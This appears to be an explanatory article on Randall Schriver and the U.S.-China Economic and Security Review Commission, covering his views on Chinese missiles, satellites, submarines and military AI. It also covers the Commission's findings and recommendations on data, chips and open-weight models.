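# Randall Schriver on China's Military Modernization, Emerging Technology and Military AI

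## Who is Randall Schriver, and which judgments are his own?

Randall Schriver is an American specialist in East Asian security. He ran the Pentagon's Indo-Pacific policy office in the first Trump administration and chaired the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) for its 2026 report. Congress created the bipartisan Commission in 2000 to report each year on what economic ties with China mean for American security. Schriver has worked for about three decades on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and on Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own.

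Schriver has spoken about Chinese missiles, satellites, submarines, cyber operations and artificial intelligence, sometimes for himself and sometimes for an institution. He has said little about military AI himself. Most of what appears under his name on that subject comes from reports with many authors, or from witnesses who testified to a body he chaired.

### Career and present posts

Schriver started in naval intelligence. According to his official biography, USCC's *Hon. Randall Schriver, Chair, 2026 Report Cycle*, he served on active duty from 1989 to 1991, deploying in the first Gulf War, and then spent nine years in the reserves, including work as an attaché at the American embassies in Beijing and Ulaanbaatar. From 1994 to 1998 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he became the senior official for relations with the PLA and for military ties with Taiwan. He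 joined the State Department in 2001 as chief of staff to the deputy secretary and later, as a deputy assistant secretary, handled China and Taiwan among other countries. In 2018 and 2019 he was Assistant Secretary of Defense for Indo-Pacific Security Affairs, leading nearly a hundred people and serving as the Secretary's principal adviser on the region.

Schriver made his career in intelligence and policy rather than engineering, and his first degree is in history. He can draw on his own dealings with the PLA, Taipei and Tokyo when he discusses how the PLA deals with foreigners or how Taipei and Tokyo react to pressure. For what a missile or an algorithm can do, he depends on other people's technical work. His daily access to Pentagon intelligence ended when he left his job there, although commissioners hold security clearances and receive classified briefings.

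USCC's *April 13 2023 Hearing Transcript* (2023) records him as an ordinary member of the Commission. He was vice chair for the 2025 report and co-chaired that year's first hearing, USCC's *Made in China 2025* (2025), on Beijing's industrial plan of that name. He became chair for the 2026 report. Senate Republican leader John Thune has reappointed him until the end of 2027.

Schriver also holds private posts. He chairs the board of the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security, a research organization formerly called the Project 2049 Institute, which he ran as president and chief executive before his Senate confirmation. He is a partner at Pacific Solutions LLC and sits on the board of the US-Taiwan Business Council, an association of companies that do business with Taiwan, including arms manufacturers. While he was at the State Department, Taiwan's president decorated him for promoting relations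 between the United States and Taiwan.

This background matters when weighing Schriver's views on Taiwan, because he has favored steady arms sales for most of his working life, and members of the council he helps direct could profit from them. He takes part in the debate over Taiwan as an advocate. In a July 2026 interview on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, he recalled bringing Elbridge Colby, later the Pentagon's policy chief, on Colby's first trip to the island, and debating him on another visit in front of Lai Ching-te, now Taiwan's president.

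None of this makes a particular claim wrong. The Commission publishes these posts itself, and outside interests are common among its members. USCC's *Commission Members* notes that vice chair Michael Kuiken sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. Party loyalty also explains little of what Schriver says. Although a Republican leader appointed him, he sharply criticized the current Trump administration's handling of Taiwan in the same interview.

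### How the Commission works

The governing statute, reproduced in USCC's *Charter*, provides for twelve members. The Speaker and minority leader of the House and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate each choose three. The Senate leaders recommend their choices to the president pro tempore, who formally appoints them. Terms last about two years. Members must have expertise in national security and in relations with China, and they elect a chair and vice chair from among themselves. Every member, including the chair, has one vote of equal weight. The USCC membership page for the 2026 cycle lists only ten members, five chosen by Republican leaders and five by Democratic ones.

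Although trade is its founding subject, the Commission also publishes on submarines and military AI because its statute requires each report to cover certain topics. These include the PLA's strategy, organization, budget and modernization, as well as China's cyber capabilities. A report is due by December 1 each year, in unclassified and classified forms.

Much of the material comes from hearings. Two commissioners preside, witnesses submit written testimony and summarize it briefly, the members question them, and the Commission posts the transcript. For USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), the Commission held six hearings with 50 witnesses. The commissioners also took briefings from the military and intelligence agencies, traveled to four Southeast Asian countries, visited companies and universities in California to learn about quantum technology, and drew on their own staff and outside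 contractors. In the following cycle, Schriver and Kuiken led a delegation to China, the first since 2019, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026).

The Commission held hearings on undersea competition in March 2026 and on China's pursuit of data in April. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on each subject.

Members then vote on the text. All twelve voted for the 2025 report, which Reva Price, then the chair, called "once again, a unanimous report" in *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* (2025). Unanimity across party lines is some evidence that the report does not just reflect one faction's views. But the wording had to be acceptable to all twelve members, and a member may vote for a long report while believing some of its claims more firmly than others.

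The Commission's reports end in recommendations. There were 28 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) for the latter figure, and each year the commissioners marked ten as the most important. *Congressional Commissions* (2008, updated January 2026), a Congressional Research Service overview, lists an advisory role among the defining features of such bodies. The Commission can hold hearings and ask the Pentagon or the CIA for information, but it cannot make law, and its recommendations bind nobody unless Congress turns them into legislation.

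### His words, the reports and the witnesses

Three kinds of evidence bear on what Schriver thinks, and they differ in how much they reveal.

The best evidence of Schriver's own judgments is what he says himself. Opening the undersea hearing, Schriver (2026), in *Opening Statement of Chair Hon. Randall Schriver*, granted that the United States still has significant advantages below the surface and warned that "advantages erode if they are not maintained." That judgment is his, but a chair's prepared statement also serves to introduce the Commission's business, and when he presented the 2025 report to the public he was largely passing on its findings. Interviews are more revealing, since he answers questions without a prepared text and goes beyond what the Commission has agreed. In the ChinaTalk conversation, he says at one point that he is "wearing my commission hat," then voices doubts about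 American readiness that are plainly his own.

Reports that Schriver approved or presented are less direct evidence of his own judgments. The 2025 report describes AI and quantum computing as dual-use technologies, with both civilian and military applications, and concludes that they "could accelerate China's military and intelligence capabilities." Schriver voted for that text and signed the letter that sent it to Congress, so it is fair to say that he endorsed the finding. But it would be wrong to quote the sentence as his, or to infer from it that he has a worked-out view of military AI. As the responsible official, he also presented to reporters the 2019 China Military Power Report, the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on Chinese military developments, but the assessment was the department's.

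Witness testimony is the weakest evidence of Schriver's own views. Joseph Lin, who heads the cyber company Twenty, told commissioners at the April 2026 data hearing, USCC's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), that China steals data to build "an AI-enabled intelligence and targeting architecture." Lin began by greeting "Chairman Schriver," but two other commissioners presided that day, and the greeting doesn't show that Schriver agreed with him.

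Witnesses on the same panel recommended different approaches, so their views cannot simply be credited to the chair. Lin thought the American response much too defensive and wanted Congress to back continuous offensive pressure on Chinese hackers and their infrastructure. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, emphasized protection, recommending more staff and money for the federal cybersecurity agency, closer sharing of threat information with AI companies, and location monitoring for restricted chips. Schriver might agree with either man, with both in part, or with neither. He has endorsed a witness's claim only if the Commission adopts it in a report he votes for, and then only in the report's wording, which may be more cautious than the witness's.

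### The PLA's three stages and the kill chain

Chinese military writing divides modernization into three stages, which Bresnick describes as successive but often overlapping in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Mechanization gives an army engines and heavy equipment, such as tanks, warships, aircraft and missiles. Informatization connects that equipment through computers and sensors, so that commanders can direct forces better, strike precisely and use space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization adds AI and other advanced technologies to support or automate sensing, decisions and weapons. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping told the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and also to speed up intelligentization, so the PLA was to work on all three at once.

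Bresnick found that, as of 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that the definitions remained deliberately vague. If an official writes only that the PLA is "intelligentizing," a reader can't tell which system does what, or whether it works.

The kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to checking the result of a strike, offers a more concrete way to think about military AI. Suppose an American destroyer is sailing 1,500 kilometers from the Chinese coast. A radar satellite picks up a large object on the water, and analysts identify it as a warship. At 30 knots the ship covers about 55 kilometers in an hour, so a single sighting is soon out of date, and other satellites, drones or long-range radars have to keep tracking it. A commander decides whether to fire and with what weapon, and a battery launches a missile. At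 five times the speed of sound, the missile takes roughly a quarter of an hour to arrive. The destroyer can move some 14 kilometers in that time, so the missile needs either updated coordinates on the way or its own sensor to find the ship at the end. Someone then has to check whether the missile hit and decide whether to fire again.

Each later stage gets a force through the same steps in less time and with fewer people. In a mechanized force, the crew of a patrol plane spots the destroyer and radios a report, which each headquarters relays by voice to the next. An informatized force connects satellite, headquarters and battery on one network, so the coordinates reach the launcher in minutes. In an intelligentized force, software might pick the destroyer out from hundreds of merchant ships, predict its course and propose a weapon, with or without a person to approve the shot.

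A kill chain fails if any step in it fails. *Opening Statement of Vice Chair Randy Schriver* (2025) names hypersonic anti-ship missiles "that could target U.S. warships" among the PLA's new capabilities, but the missile is only one part of the chain. Asked in the ChinaTalk interview whether Japan could fight without American help, Schriver replied that its new long-range weapons still rely heavily on American sensing and tracking. He thought Japan would need years to build a fully independent kill chain, which would require satellites, airborne sensors and a great deal of data integration. China's ability to hit a moving ship likewise depends on the rest of its kill chain as well as the number of missiles it has.

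### Reading what China writes

Schriver judges Chinese intentions by taking China at its word. He told ChinaTalk, a little ironically, that his think tank has "a very sophisticated approach": "we read what they write and we listen to what they say." He also likes the analyst James Mulvenon's line that "the first line of encryption for the Chinese is Chinese," which he takes to mean that anyone who gets past the language will find Beijing fairly open about its ambitions.

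This approach has merit because Chinese officers and defense scholars publish a lot, mostly in Chinese and for each other, and English-speaking analysts have read only part of it. Bresnick, for example, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. The writers hoped that AI would let China catch up with the United States or overtake it. Many also believed that the PLA was still behind, and they worried about poor data, weak testing and AI systems that commanders could not trust, doubts that do not appear in the official slogans.

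But published writing is better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has. Bresnick warns that the writers he studied may not know about the newest systems, may not be free to discuss them, and may censor themselves, so their perceptions may not match reality. A witness from the Center for a New American Security similarly told the Commission that China's military uses of AI are "still shrouded in secrecy" (CNAS 2024).

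The Chinese government says different things to different audiences, so it is not always clear which statements to believe. The USCC's 2025 report found that Chinese statements for foreign audiences played down the possibility of an invasion of Taiwan, while propaganda at home said that Taiwan's "provocations" could justify military action in the near future. This is a reason to read the Chinese version. In practice, Schriver believes China's stated ambitions and discounts its reassurances. He dismisses assurances from Chinese friends that there is no real alignment with Russia, Iran and North Korea, and he calls the Chinese "master manipulators of history."

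That rule is defensible, since a government has more reason to hide hostile plans than to invent them. It is weakest when a government benefits from appearing threatening. Schriver thinks Beijing would prefer to win Taiwan without fighting, and a state with that aim gains from looking stronger and more determined than it is. He makes some allowance for this. He says the PLA must be ready by 2027, but he calls that year "a be-ready-by date, not necessarily a go date," and he points to the purges in the PLA's upper ranks and its lack of combat since 1979.

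## Which Chinese military technologies has Schriver singled out?

Schriver gave his broadest public survey of Chinese military technology on May 3, 2019, when he presented that year's China Military Power Report at the Pentagon. In *Briefing and Q&A on Military and Security Developments in China* (Schriver, 2019), he summarized the Defense Department's findings in prepared remarks and then took questions from reporters.

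A Fox News reporter asked Schriver where Chinese forces had made the most gains. He chose missiles, saying that China had made "tremendous progress" in projecting power with ballistic and cruise missiles. He added that it had "invested a lot in cyber, space, hypersonics, A.I." Later in the briefing, he said China excelled at missiles and was advancing rapidly in cyber and space. He mentioned AI only once, at the end of the list of investments, and did not say how much progress the PLA had made with it.

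### Missiles, ships and aircraft

Schriver singled out the DF-26, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that China was building in growing numbers. Its range of about 4,000 kilometers is enough to reach the American bases on Guam from the Chinese mainland. Schriver said it could make precise conventional or nuclear strikes on land and naval targets in the western Pacific and the Indian Ocean. With older weapons, China would have had to get bombers or submarines past American defenses to threaten a carrier that far out. A DF-26 crew can fire from a truck deep inland, provided that someone else locates the carrier. The missile poses a further danger because the side under attack cannot tell from the launch whether the warhead is conventional or nuclear.

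China had a head start with such weapons because it never joined the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Schriver recalled that Admiral Harry Harris, a former American commander in the Pacific, used to say that 90 percent of China's ballistic and cruise missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. The United States withdrew from the treaty three months after the briefing.

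Schriver described the Renhai-class cruiser, armed with long-range anti-ship cruise missiles, as the future main escort for China's aircraft carriers. The cruiser lets the Chinese navy operate farther from home, beyond the land-based aircraft and missile batteries that can protect its ships near the coast. He also pointed to the J-20, a stealth fighter whose shape and coatings reflect less radar energy back to an enemy's receiver. If radar detects the fighter late, it might get close enough to shoot down the tankers and radar planes that American fighters depend on over the Pacific.

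Schriver expected China's first home-built carrier and first Renhai cruiser to enter service during 2019. The carrier, the *Shandong*, did so that December, and the cruiser followed in January 2020. He also said the J-20 fighter might come online in 2019, but China's air force had announced in February 2018 that it was joining combat units. These forecasts took little foresight, since satellite photographs show a carrier's progress in the shipyard.

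It is harder to judge how well the PLA would use this equipment. A reporter asked Schriver whether China's goal of a "world-class" military by 2049 meant that it was still decades behind. He gave no number of years, but said that the PLA's training was less complex than American training and that it was "not quite there yet" in integrating command, control and intelligence. He said it did have "niche areas of excellence." The Star's *Why submarine attacks may prove to be the Achilles’ heel* (2026) reported that the Chinese navy still lagged behind the American one in undersea warfare, which could leave its new carriers exposed.

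### How China acquires technology

In the same briefing, Schriver said China obtains foreign military technology by hacking, by investing in companies that own it, and by exploiting the access that private Chinese citizens have to it abroad. He said that in 2018 these efforts had targeted aviation and anti-submarine technology in particular.

Under civil-military integration, China's leadership gives civilian companies incentives to enter the defense market, hoping for more innovation at lower cost. The policy also makes foreign technology more useful to the PLA, because what a civilian firm buys legally may end up in a weapon. Schriver thought the industrial plan Made in China 2025 helped the military indirectly in this way. He said Beijing had softened its language about the plan once foreigners became worried but had not changed its goals. When a reporter asked about American companies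 that wanted both Pentagon contracts and Chinese customers, he did not tell them to choose, but he warned that they might have to one day.

An Associated Press reporter asked whether Chinese cyber activity was getting worse and whether anything the United States had done was having an effect. Schriver called the threat "persistent" and the Chinese "very aggressive." The change, he said, was that Americans were more aware of the problem and were doing more to protect themselves. That doesn't really answer either question, and he offered no figures that would show whether the activity was increasing. Greater awareness also makes the trend harder to judge, because defenders who look harder will find more break-ins even if the number of attacks hasn't risen.

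### Satellites and anti-satellite weapons

Schriver was most guarded about space. A reporter asked why the Pentagon's report didn't mention that China had put an anti-satellite missile into an operational unit, as the acting defense secretary had said in April. Schriver said he would not discuss "a specific milestone" and pointed instead to a January 2007 test, in which China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The reporter was asking about a more advanced capability, since an operational unit has the launchers and trained crews to hit satellites in a war, while a successful test shows only that a missile can hit one.

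Six years later, Schriver (2025) was much blunter in *Opening Statement*, calling China's growing space capabilities "a direct threat to U.S. national security." He said they multiply China's combat power and could keep the United States from responding quickly to a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. He was introducing USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which has a chapter on China's ambitions in space, and he no longer had to worry about what the Pentagon was willing to confirm. He still did not name any space weapons, so the warning was no more specific than the one in 2019.

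Satellites add to combat power largely by finding targets. Camera satellites take detailed pictures, but clouds block their view and most need daylight. Radar satellites work at night and in bad weather, although a ship may appear as little more than a bright spot. Others detect radar and radio signals, so they miss a ship that isn't transmitting. A force with all three kinds can use one to cover another's blind spots. Communications satellites then relay the sighting to a headquarters, and navigation satellites help guide a missile to the target.

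With more satellites, less time passes between sightings of a ship. If one satellite spots a destroyer sailing at 30 knots and the next passes over 12 hours later, the ship could be anywhere within about 670 kilometers, a circle of some 1.4 million square kilometers. If enough satellites cut the gap to half an hour, the circle shrinks to about 2,400 square kilometers, which a single radar image can cover. A force that already has plenty of DF-26s may gain more from adding satellites than from adding missiles.

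American forces in the Pacific depend on satellites too, for communications, navigation and warning of missile launches, so an anti-satellite weapon could slow them down. But a weapon that scatters debris also endangers the attacker's own satellites, and China has more to lose with each satellite it launches. Jamming a satellite's signals leaves no debris, so it may be the more likely choice early in a conflict.

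### Landing barges and hypersonic missiles

The November 2025 statement also listed equipment that Schriver said the PLA had introduced in the previous year and could use in an invasion of Taiwan. Two of the items, self-propelled landing barges and what he called the world's largest amphibious assault ship, would help put troops ashore. The barges lower legs to the seabed, raise themselves above the waves and link into a long pier, so ordinary ferries can unload vehicles where there is no port. The ship carries troops, landing craft and aircraft.

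The systems Schriver described as "introduced" vary widely in readiness. The assault ship, the *Sichuan*, had begun its first sea trials only days before he spoke, and a new ship usually needs many months of trials and training before it is fit for combat.

He also named hypersonic anti-ship missiles. At the 2019 briefing, he had said only that China had tested a hypersonic glide vehicle. When a reporter asked when it would become operational, he answered, "I don't have an estimate, no." Five months later, China paraded the DF-17, a missile that carries such a vehicle.

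Hypersonic weapons and the warheads of many ordinary ballistic missiles both travel at more than five times the speed of sound, but they take different paths. A ballistic warhead follows a high arc that a computer can predict from early radar readings. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket, flies lower and turns on the way, so a ship's radar detects it later and the crew cannot be sure where to aim an interceptor. China displayed several hypersonic anti-ship missiles at a parade in September 2025, but that does not show whether they can hit a moving ship. Doing so is difficult at that speed because the missile has only seconds to correct its course and the heat of flight can interfere with its sensors.

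### Submarines and the search for them

The Pentagon briefing included one sentence on the anti-submarine technology that China was seeking in 2018. In 2026 USCC gave undersea competition a chapter, "Active Intercept: China's Efforts to Narrow U.S. Undersea Advantage." A recollection in the transcript of the preceding hearing, USCC's *Part of Your World* (2026), helps explain Schriver's interest. He and one of the witnesses, Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, now head of the Office of Naval Intelligence, had trained together at the Navy's intelligence school. They studied Soviet systems there, and Schriver remembered the Chinese navy as "a bit of an afterthought."

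Brookes told the commissioners that China has about 60 submarines and will probably have 70 by 2027 and 80 by 2035. More than 50 of the current submarines are diesel-electric, but China is moving to building only nuclear-powered ones, which would make up about half of the 2035 fleet. A diesel-electric submarine has to come near the surface periodically to run its engines and recharge its batteries. A nuclear one can stay down for months and sustain high speeds, which makes it much more useful far from China.

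Shipyard output lends some support to these projections. According to Kuiken, China launched ten nuclear-powered submarines in the past five years, up from three in the five years before. But growing from 60 to 70 boats by 2027 would require a faster rate, so that forecast depends on already-launched submarines or more diesel boats entering service quickly.

When a reporter asked in 2019 whether China had a nuclear triad, meaning nuclear weapons it can deliver from land, air and sea, Schriver would say only that it was heading that way. That expectation has also held up well. Brookes testified that China's six ballistic missile submarines can now hit parts of the United States from protected waters near China. Demarest (2026), in *China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage*, noted that one of them launched a missile with a dummy warhead far into the Pacific that summer. Schriver also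 thought in 2019 that the Arctic might become a safe harbor for these submarines, but Brookes placed their refuges in China's near seas.

In the same article, Schriver described Chinese submarines as "getting quieter and, thus, getting better." Quietness matters because navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, cutting a submarine's noise by six decibels halves the distance at which a given microphone can detect it and reduces the area in which it is audible by three quarters.

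China's most immediate undersea priority is "finding" American submarines, ahead of sinking them, according to the Commission's chapter as quoted by Demarest. Brookes (2026) explained in his written testimony that the PLA is linking sensors and platforms in the air, on the surface, under water and on the seabed into one network, which it hopes will force enemy submarines to leave. American officials often call the seabed part the "Underwater Great Wall."

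Schriver told Demarest that Chinese sensing and tracking were improving, partly because of "all the mapping they've been doing," and that the military benefits from commercial interest in seabed mining. Measuring the water helps because the speed of sound changes with temperature, salinity and depth, which bends the sound's path and leaves zones where a submarine can hide from a nearby sonar. A navy with those measurements knows better where the zones are and where to put its sensors. Brookes added that seabed surveys help submarines navigate and show where China could anchor sensors or weapons.

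There is less evidence about how much of China's ocean research serves this purpose. Macias, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *China’s Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance*, tracked more than 200 research ships and compared China's with those of 47 other countries. The Chinese ships spent a significantly larger share of their time on the high seas near critical infrastructure such as communications cables. This fits Schriver's account, but a ship's position does not show what its crew is measuring or who receives the data. Loitering near cables may also have more to do with sabotage than with hunting submarines.

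It is similarly hard to tell how many unmanned vehicles China's navy can actually use, though the effort to develop them is large and well funded. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, testified that at least 48 Chinese universities and 45 companies were working on underwater drones by 2021. China has since unveiled extra-large models, and Brookes said it has shown designs for scouting, laying mines and making one-way attacks.

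Better sensors will not make the ocean transparent. Vice Admiral Richard Seif, commander of the American submarine force, expected the Chinese network to narrow "the stealth margin in specific chokepoints and operating areas." Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent, even with advances in AI. Brookes reported that PLA academics see a high risk of American surveillance detecting China's submarines as they leave port.

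### What changed between 2019 and 2026

In 2019 Schriver talked mostly about the targets the PLA could hit and the range of its weapons, but by 2026 he was talking more about its ability to detect things. In his 2019 briefing he mentioned submarines but did not list the seabed among the new areas in which China was investing. He now treats sensors, ocean mapping and underwater drones as serious threats in themselves.

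Part of this shift comes from his change of job. The 2019 briefing covered the whole Chinese military because the Pentagon's report did, whereas the Commission picks a few subjects each year and its chair speaks about those. The shift doesn't necessarily mean that he now worries less about missiles or cyber theft.

Schriver's view of the undersea balance worsened during 2026. At the March hearing, he warned that American advantages would erode if the country failed to maintain them. By December, he told Demarest that the United States still had an edge but that the "decisive advantage we've been relying on" was already eroding. That is more pessimistic than the submarine force's assessment in March, when Seif told the hearing that the undersea domain "remains a decisive U.S. advantage," though one being tested. Brookes thought that China might credibly challenge that advantage by 2040.

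## What do Schriver and his Commission say about China's military use of AI?

Schriver made his clearest remarks on military AI at a Commission hearing on February 1, 2024, when he was an ordinary member. He asked the witnesses three questions and added a few comments. He does not appear to have discussed intelligentized warfare at length in public. The Commission has written much more about it, especially in the 2026 report.

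### Schriver's questions in 2024

One panel at the USCC hearing *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) discussed how China hoped to transform its military through AI and quantum technology. Schriver told the witnesses that "the stakes are very high," since they had said AI could shift the military balance in China's favor. He was mainly concerned that it would be hard to track a Chinese capability from concept and research to actual use, which he described as "seeing it in training for particular contingencies." He also expected it to be hard to distinguish AI-generated disinformation from ordinary disinformation.

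Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, had recommended "bold action" to hold back China's military AI. Schriver noticed that the recommendation lacked specifics and asked for some. Stokes cited the export controls on advanced chips that the United States imposed in October 2022. He thought that they were about bold enough, but that Chinese buyers could get around them by using smugglers or renting computing power through the cloud. He also said Washington had to think about open-source algorithms, data and skilled people.

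Another commissioner, Aaron Friedberg, asked whether controls could apply only to military AI. Stokes thought that would be very hard, if not impossible, especially in China. Controls strict enough to slow the PLA will therefore also hurt ordinary Chinese companies and the American firms that sell to them.

Schriver then asked Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, whether social media companies could easily identify AI-generated content. Beauchamp-Mustafaga said producing such content was much easier than detecting it. Schriver still thought labeling could be "low hanging fruit if we can actually do it." That condition would be hard to meet, because even if American AI companies agreed to mark their models' output, a PLA propaganda unit running its own model would not.

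Both men also favored talking to China about military AI, but Schriver asked what the United States could expect from "an interlocutor that still claims that the spy balloon was a weather balloon." Stokes expected only basic exchanges at first, on the risks each side saw, how each tested its weapons, and whether AI would have any role in controlling nuclear forces. He said a verifiable arms control agreement was "miles, perhaps even decades away," partly because AI is technically difficult to verify.

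The Commission went further in its report that November than Schriver had at the hearing. It wrote in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024) that new technologies could "alter the character of warfare" and that whichever country led in the key ones would tip the balance of power in its favor.

### From factory data and stolen data to military systems

USCC's 2026 report has one chapter on data, "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize," and another on AI, "Silicon to Sovereignty." The Commission had already made much of its case about data at its April hearing and in an August staff brief, *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026).

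The brief starts from a shortage of AI training data. Developers have used up most of the open web, so an advantage now depends on data that nobody can scrape, such as companies' internal records and measurements of the physical world. A robot learns partly from recordings of other robots at work, including camera images, joint positions and grip force. Nigel Cory, a consultant, told the USCC in April that American companies each keep such recordings to themselves. He said China makes its companies use a standard format, so one firm can learn from another's robots.

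Chen (2026), in *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage*, reported for Reuters that the Commission thought China could get ahead in AI by treating data as a national asset. Guancha (2026), a nationalist Chinese news site, retold the Reuters story with some hostility and added that, according to the brief, China might lead in robot software for both commercial and military use.

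Factory data are likely to help the PLA with supply and maintenance sooner than with targeting. Software that has learned to handle unfamiliar parts in a car plant might help a military robot load ammunition or repair an aircraft. It would do much less to help a missile battery find a destroyer, because that takes radar images and sonar recordings of real warships, which factories don't produce. Factories are also orderly places, without the smoke, decoys and jamming that an enemy will use in a war.

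Stolen data have more direct military uses. Lin, the cyber executive who told the April hearing that China was building an AI-enabled targeting system, explained that phone records can show who associates with whom and location data can show where people go. Lin added that health and financial records can expose personal weaknesses that an intelligence service could exploit, and that maintenance and supplier records can show where American forces might face shortages.

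The danger grows when someone combines these records. One sailor's phone going silent means little, but if a hundred phones that usually gather near the same pier go silent on the same morning, a ship has probably sailed. An analyst with clean data could spot that using simple statistics. AI helps most when the records are messy, with names spelled several ways and files in different formats, and when there are too many for people to read.

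Lin cited press reports that Israel had combined intelligence, hacking and data analysis to locate and strike Iranian leaders. The example shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence that the PLA could do the same against American forces, which would be trying to hide and might be thousands of kilometers away.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a Commission staff paper published in March, connected industrial data to China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Luong's first loop, which is digital, Chinese labs release cheap models, developers around the world use and adapt them, and the improvements attract more users. Developers had already made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. In the second loop, which is physical, Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots use AI and generate data as they work, and those data help improve the models,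 according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

The physical loop works only if the data get back to the people who build models. A factory can download Qwen and run it on its own servers without sending Alibaba any data. China's data policies therefore matter. According to Guancha, companies have begun listing their datasets on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. In its China Bulletin of November 10, USCC reported that Beijing had also launched a state-owned National Data Group, and noted proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. If those rules cover downloadable models, Beijing would be slowing its own digital loop.

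The PLA would also have to get the data and use them. Cory testified that Chinese law places no meaningful limits on the government's access to company data. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga had said in 2024 that outsiders could not easily tell how good the PLA's data were, how well it managed them, or how much of the data collected by other Chinese agencies its researchers could use. The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* (2026) points to the creation of an Information Support Force as a sign that the PLA increasingly treats data as a military resource. A reorganization is better evidence of this than a slogan, because it requires spending money and disrupting careers, but the data the new force inherits may still be bad.

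### Where chips limit China

The AI chapter covers chips, the software used to program them, the models that run on them and the applications people use. According to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, the Commission found that the PLA is seeking advanced chips from the American company Nvidia for intelligentized warfare because Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, still fall well short of Nvidia's. The Commission called China's shortfall in computing power considerable and attributed it mainly to American export controls.

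According to the Commission, China still has trouble making processors, memory and chipmaking equipment, and replacing CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. These problems make one another worse. A fast processor sits idle if its memory can't supply data quickly enough. Because developers have written so much AI code for CUDA, a laboratory that switches to Huawei chips may have to rewrite and retest its programs.

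Export controls probably explain much of the shortage, but Beijing has contributed to it. Lohn, the Georgetown researcher, told the April hearing that Washington had loosened its controls in 2025 and that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. He thought Beijing wanted to support its own industry and avoid relying on technology that the United States could cut off in a conflict. Meanwhile, he said, Chinese companies were smuggling in billions of dollars' worth of American chips.

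Newtalk also described procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which PLA-linked organizations repeatedly sought high-end Nvidia chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. These requests do not prove that the chips were delivered, and the earliest predate the broad controls of 2022, so not all of them are evidence of evasion. Stronger evidence comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions but recently acquired restricted Nvidia H200 chips and rented computing power.

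Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in countries such as Malaysia. Stokes described this gap to Schriver in February 2024. Newtalk reported that Washington issued new rules to close it nearly three years later, in the week the Commission published its report.

A shortage of chips limits some military uses of AI much more than others. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips working together for weeks or months, while running a finished model takes far fewer. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H200 chips has roughly 1,100 gigabytes of memory, so a headquarters could run the whole model on one machine. The headquarters would need many more machines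 to serve thousands of officers or to analyze a constant stream of satellite images.

Luong made a similar point about industry. American controls mainly restrict the training of frontier models and do little to restrict the data Chinese factories produce. As open models reduce the computing power needed for everyday use, China's ability to gather that data depends less and less on the best chips.

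Chinese developers have also found ways to save on training. Lohn said that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had accused China of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. He said theft and China's own inventiveness had kept Chinese companies close behind American ones, by common estimates only six or seven months. If so, the PLA can download a model nearly as good as the American ones without training one itself, though it would still need specialized systems for tasks such as reading sonar.

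### The recommendations

According to Radio Free Asia, the Commission recommended independent security assessments and time-limited authorization before Americans use Chinese open-weight models for purposes such as critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. It also wanted suppliers to disclose more about where their models come from. A time limit makes sense because developers often update models, and an assessment of one version may not hold for the next.

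The Commission wants Congress to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that companies selling advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The requirement would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into a working unit.

Neither measure would do much to stop the PLA from using AI. Security reviews protect American users from flaws or hidden behavior in Chinese models, but the PLA can still run those models in China. An exporter could truthfully certify that a sale left enough chips for American buyers, even if the customer later passed the chips it bought to a military laboratory. Preventing such transfers would still depend on export licensing and on enforcement, which Lohn told the Commission had historically lacked money.

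The Commission's data recommendations address part of Lin's warning. They would require data brokers to get people's consent before selling their information, and would bar brokers from transferring sensitive data to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction, even with consent. This could close a legal route for China to buy information about Americans, though it would not stop hackers from stealing it.

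### The trip to China

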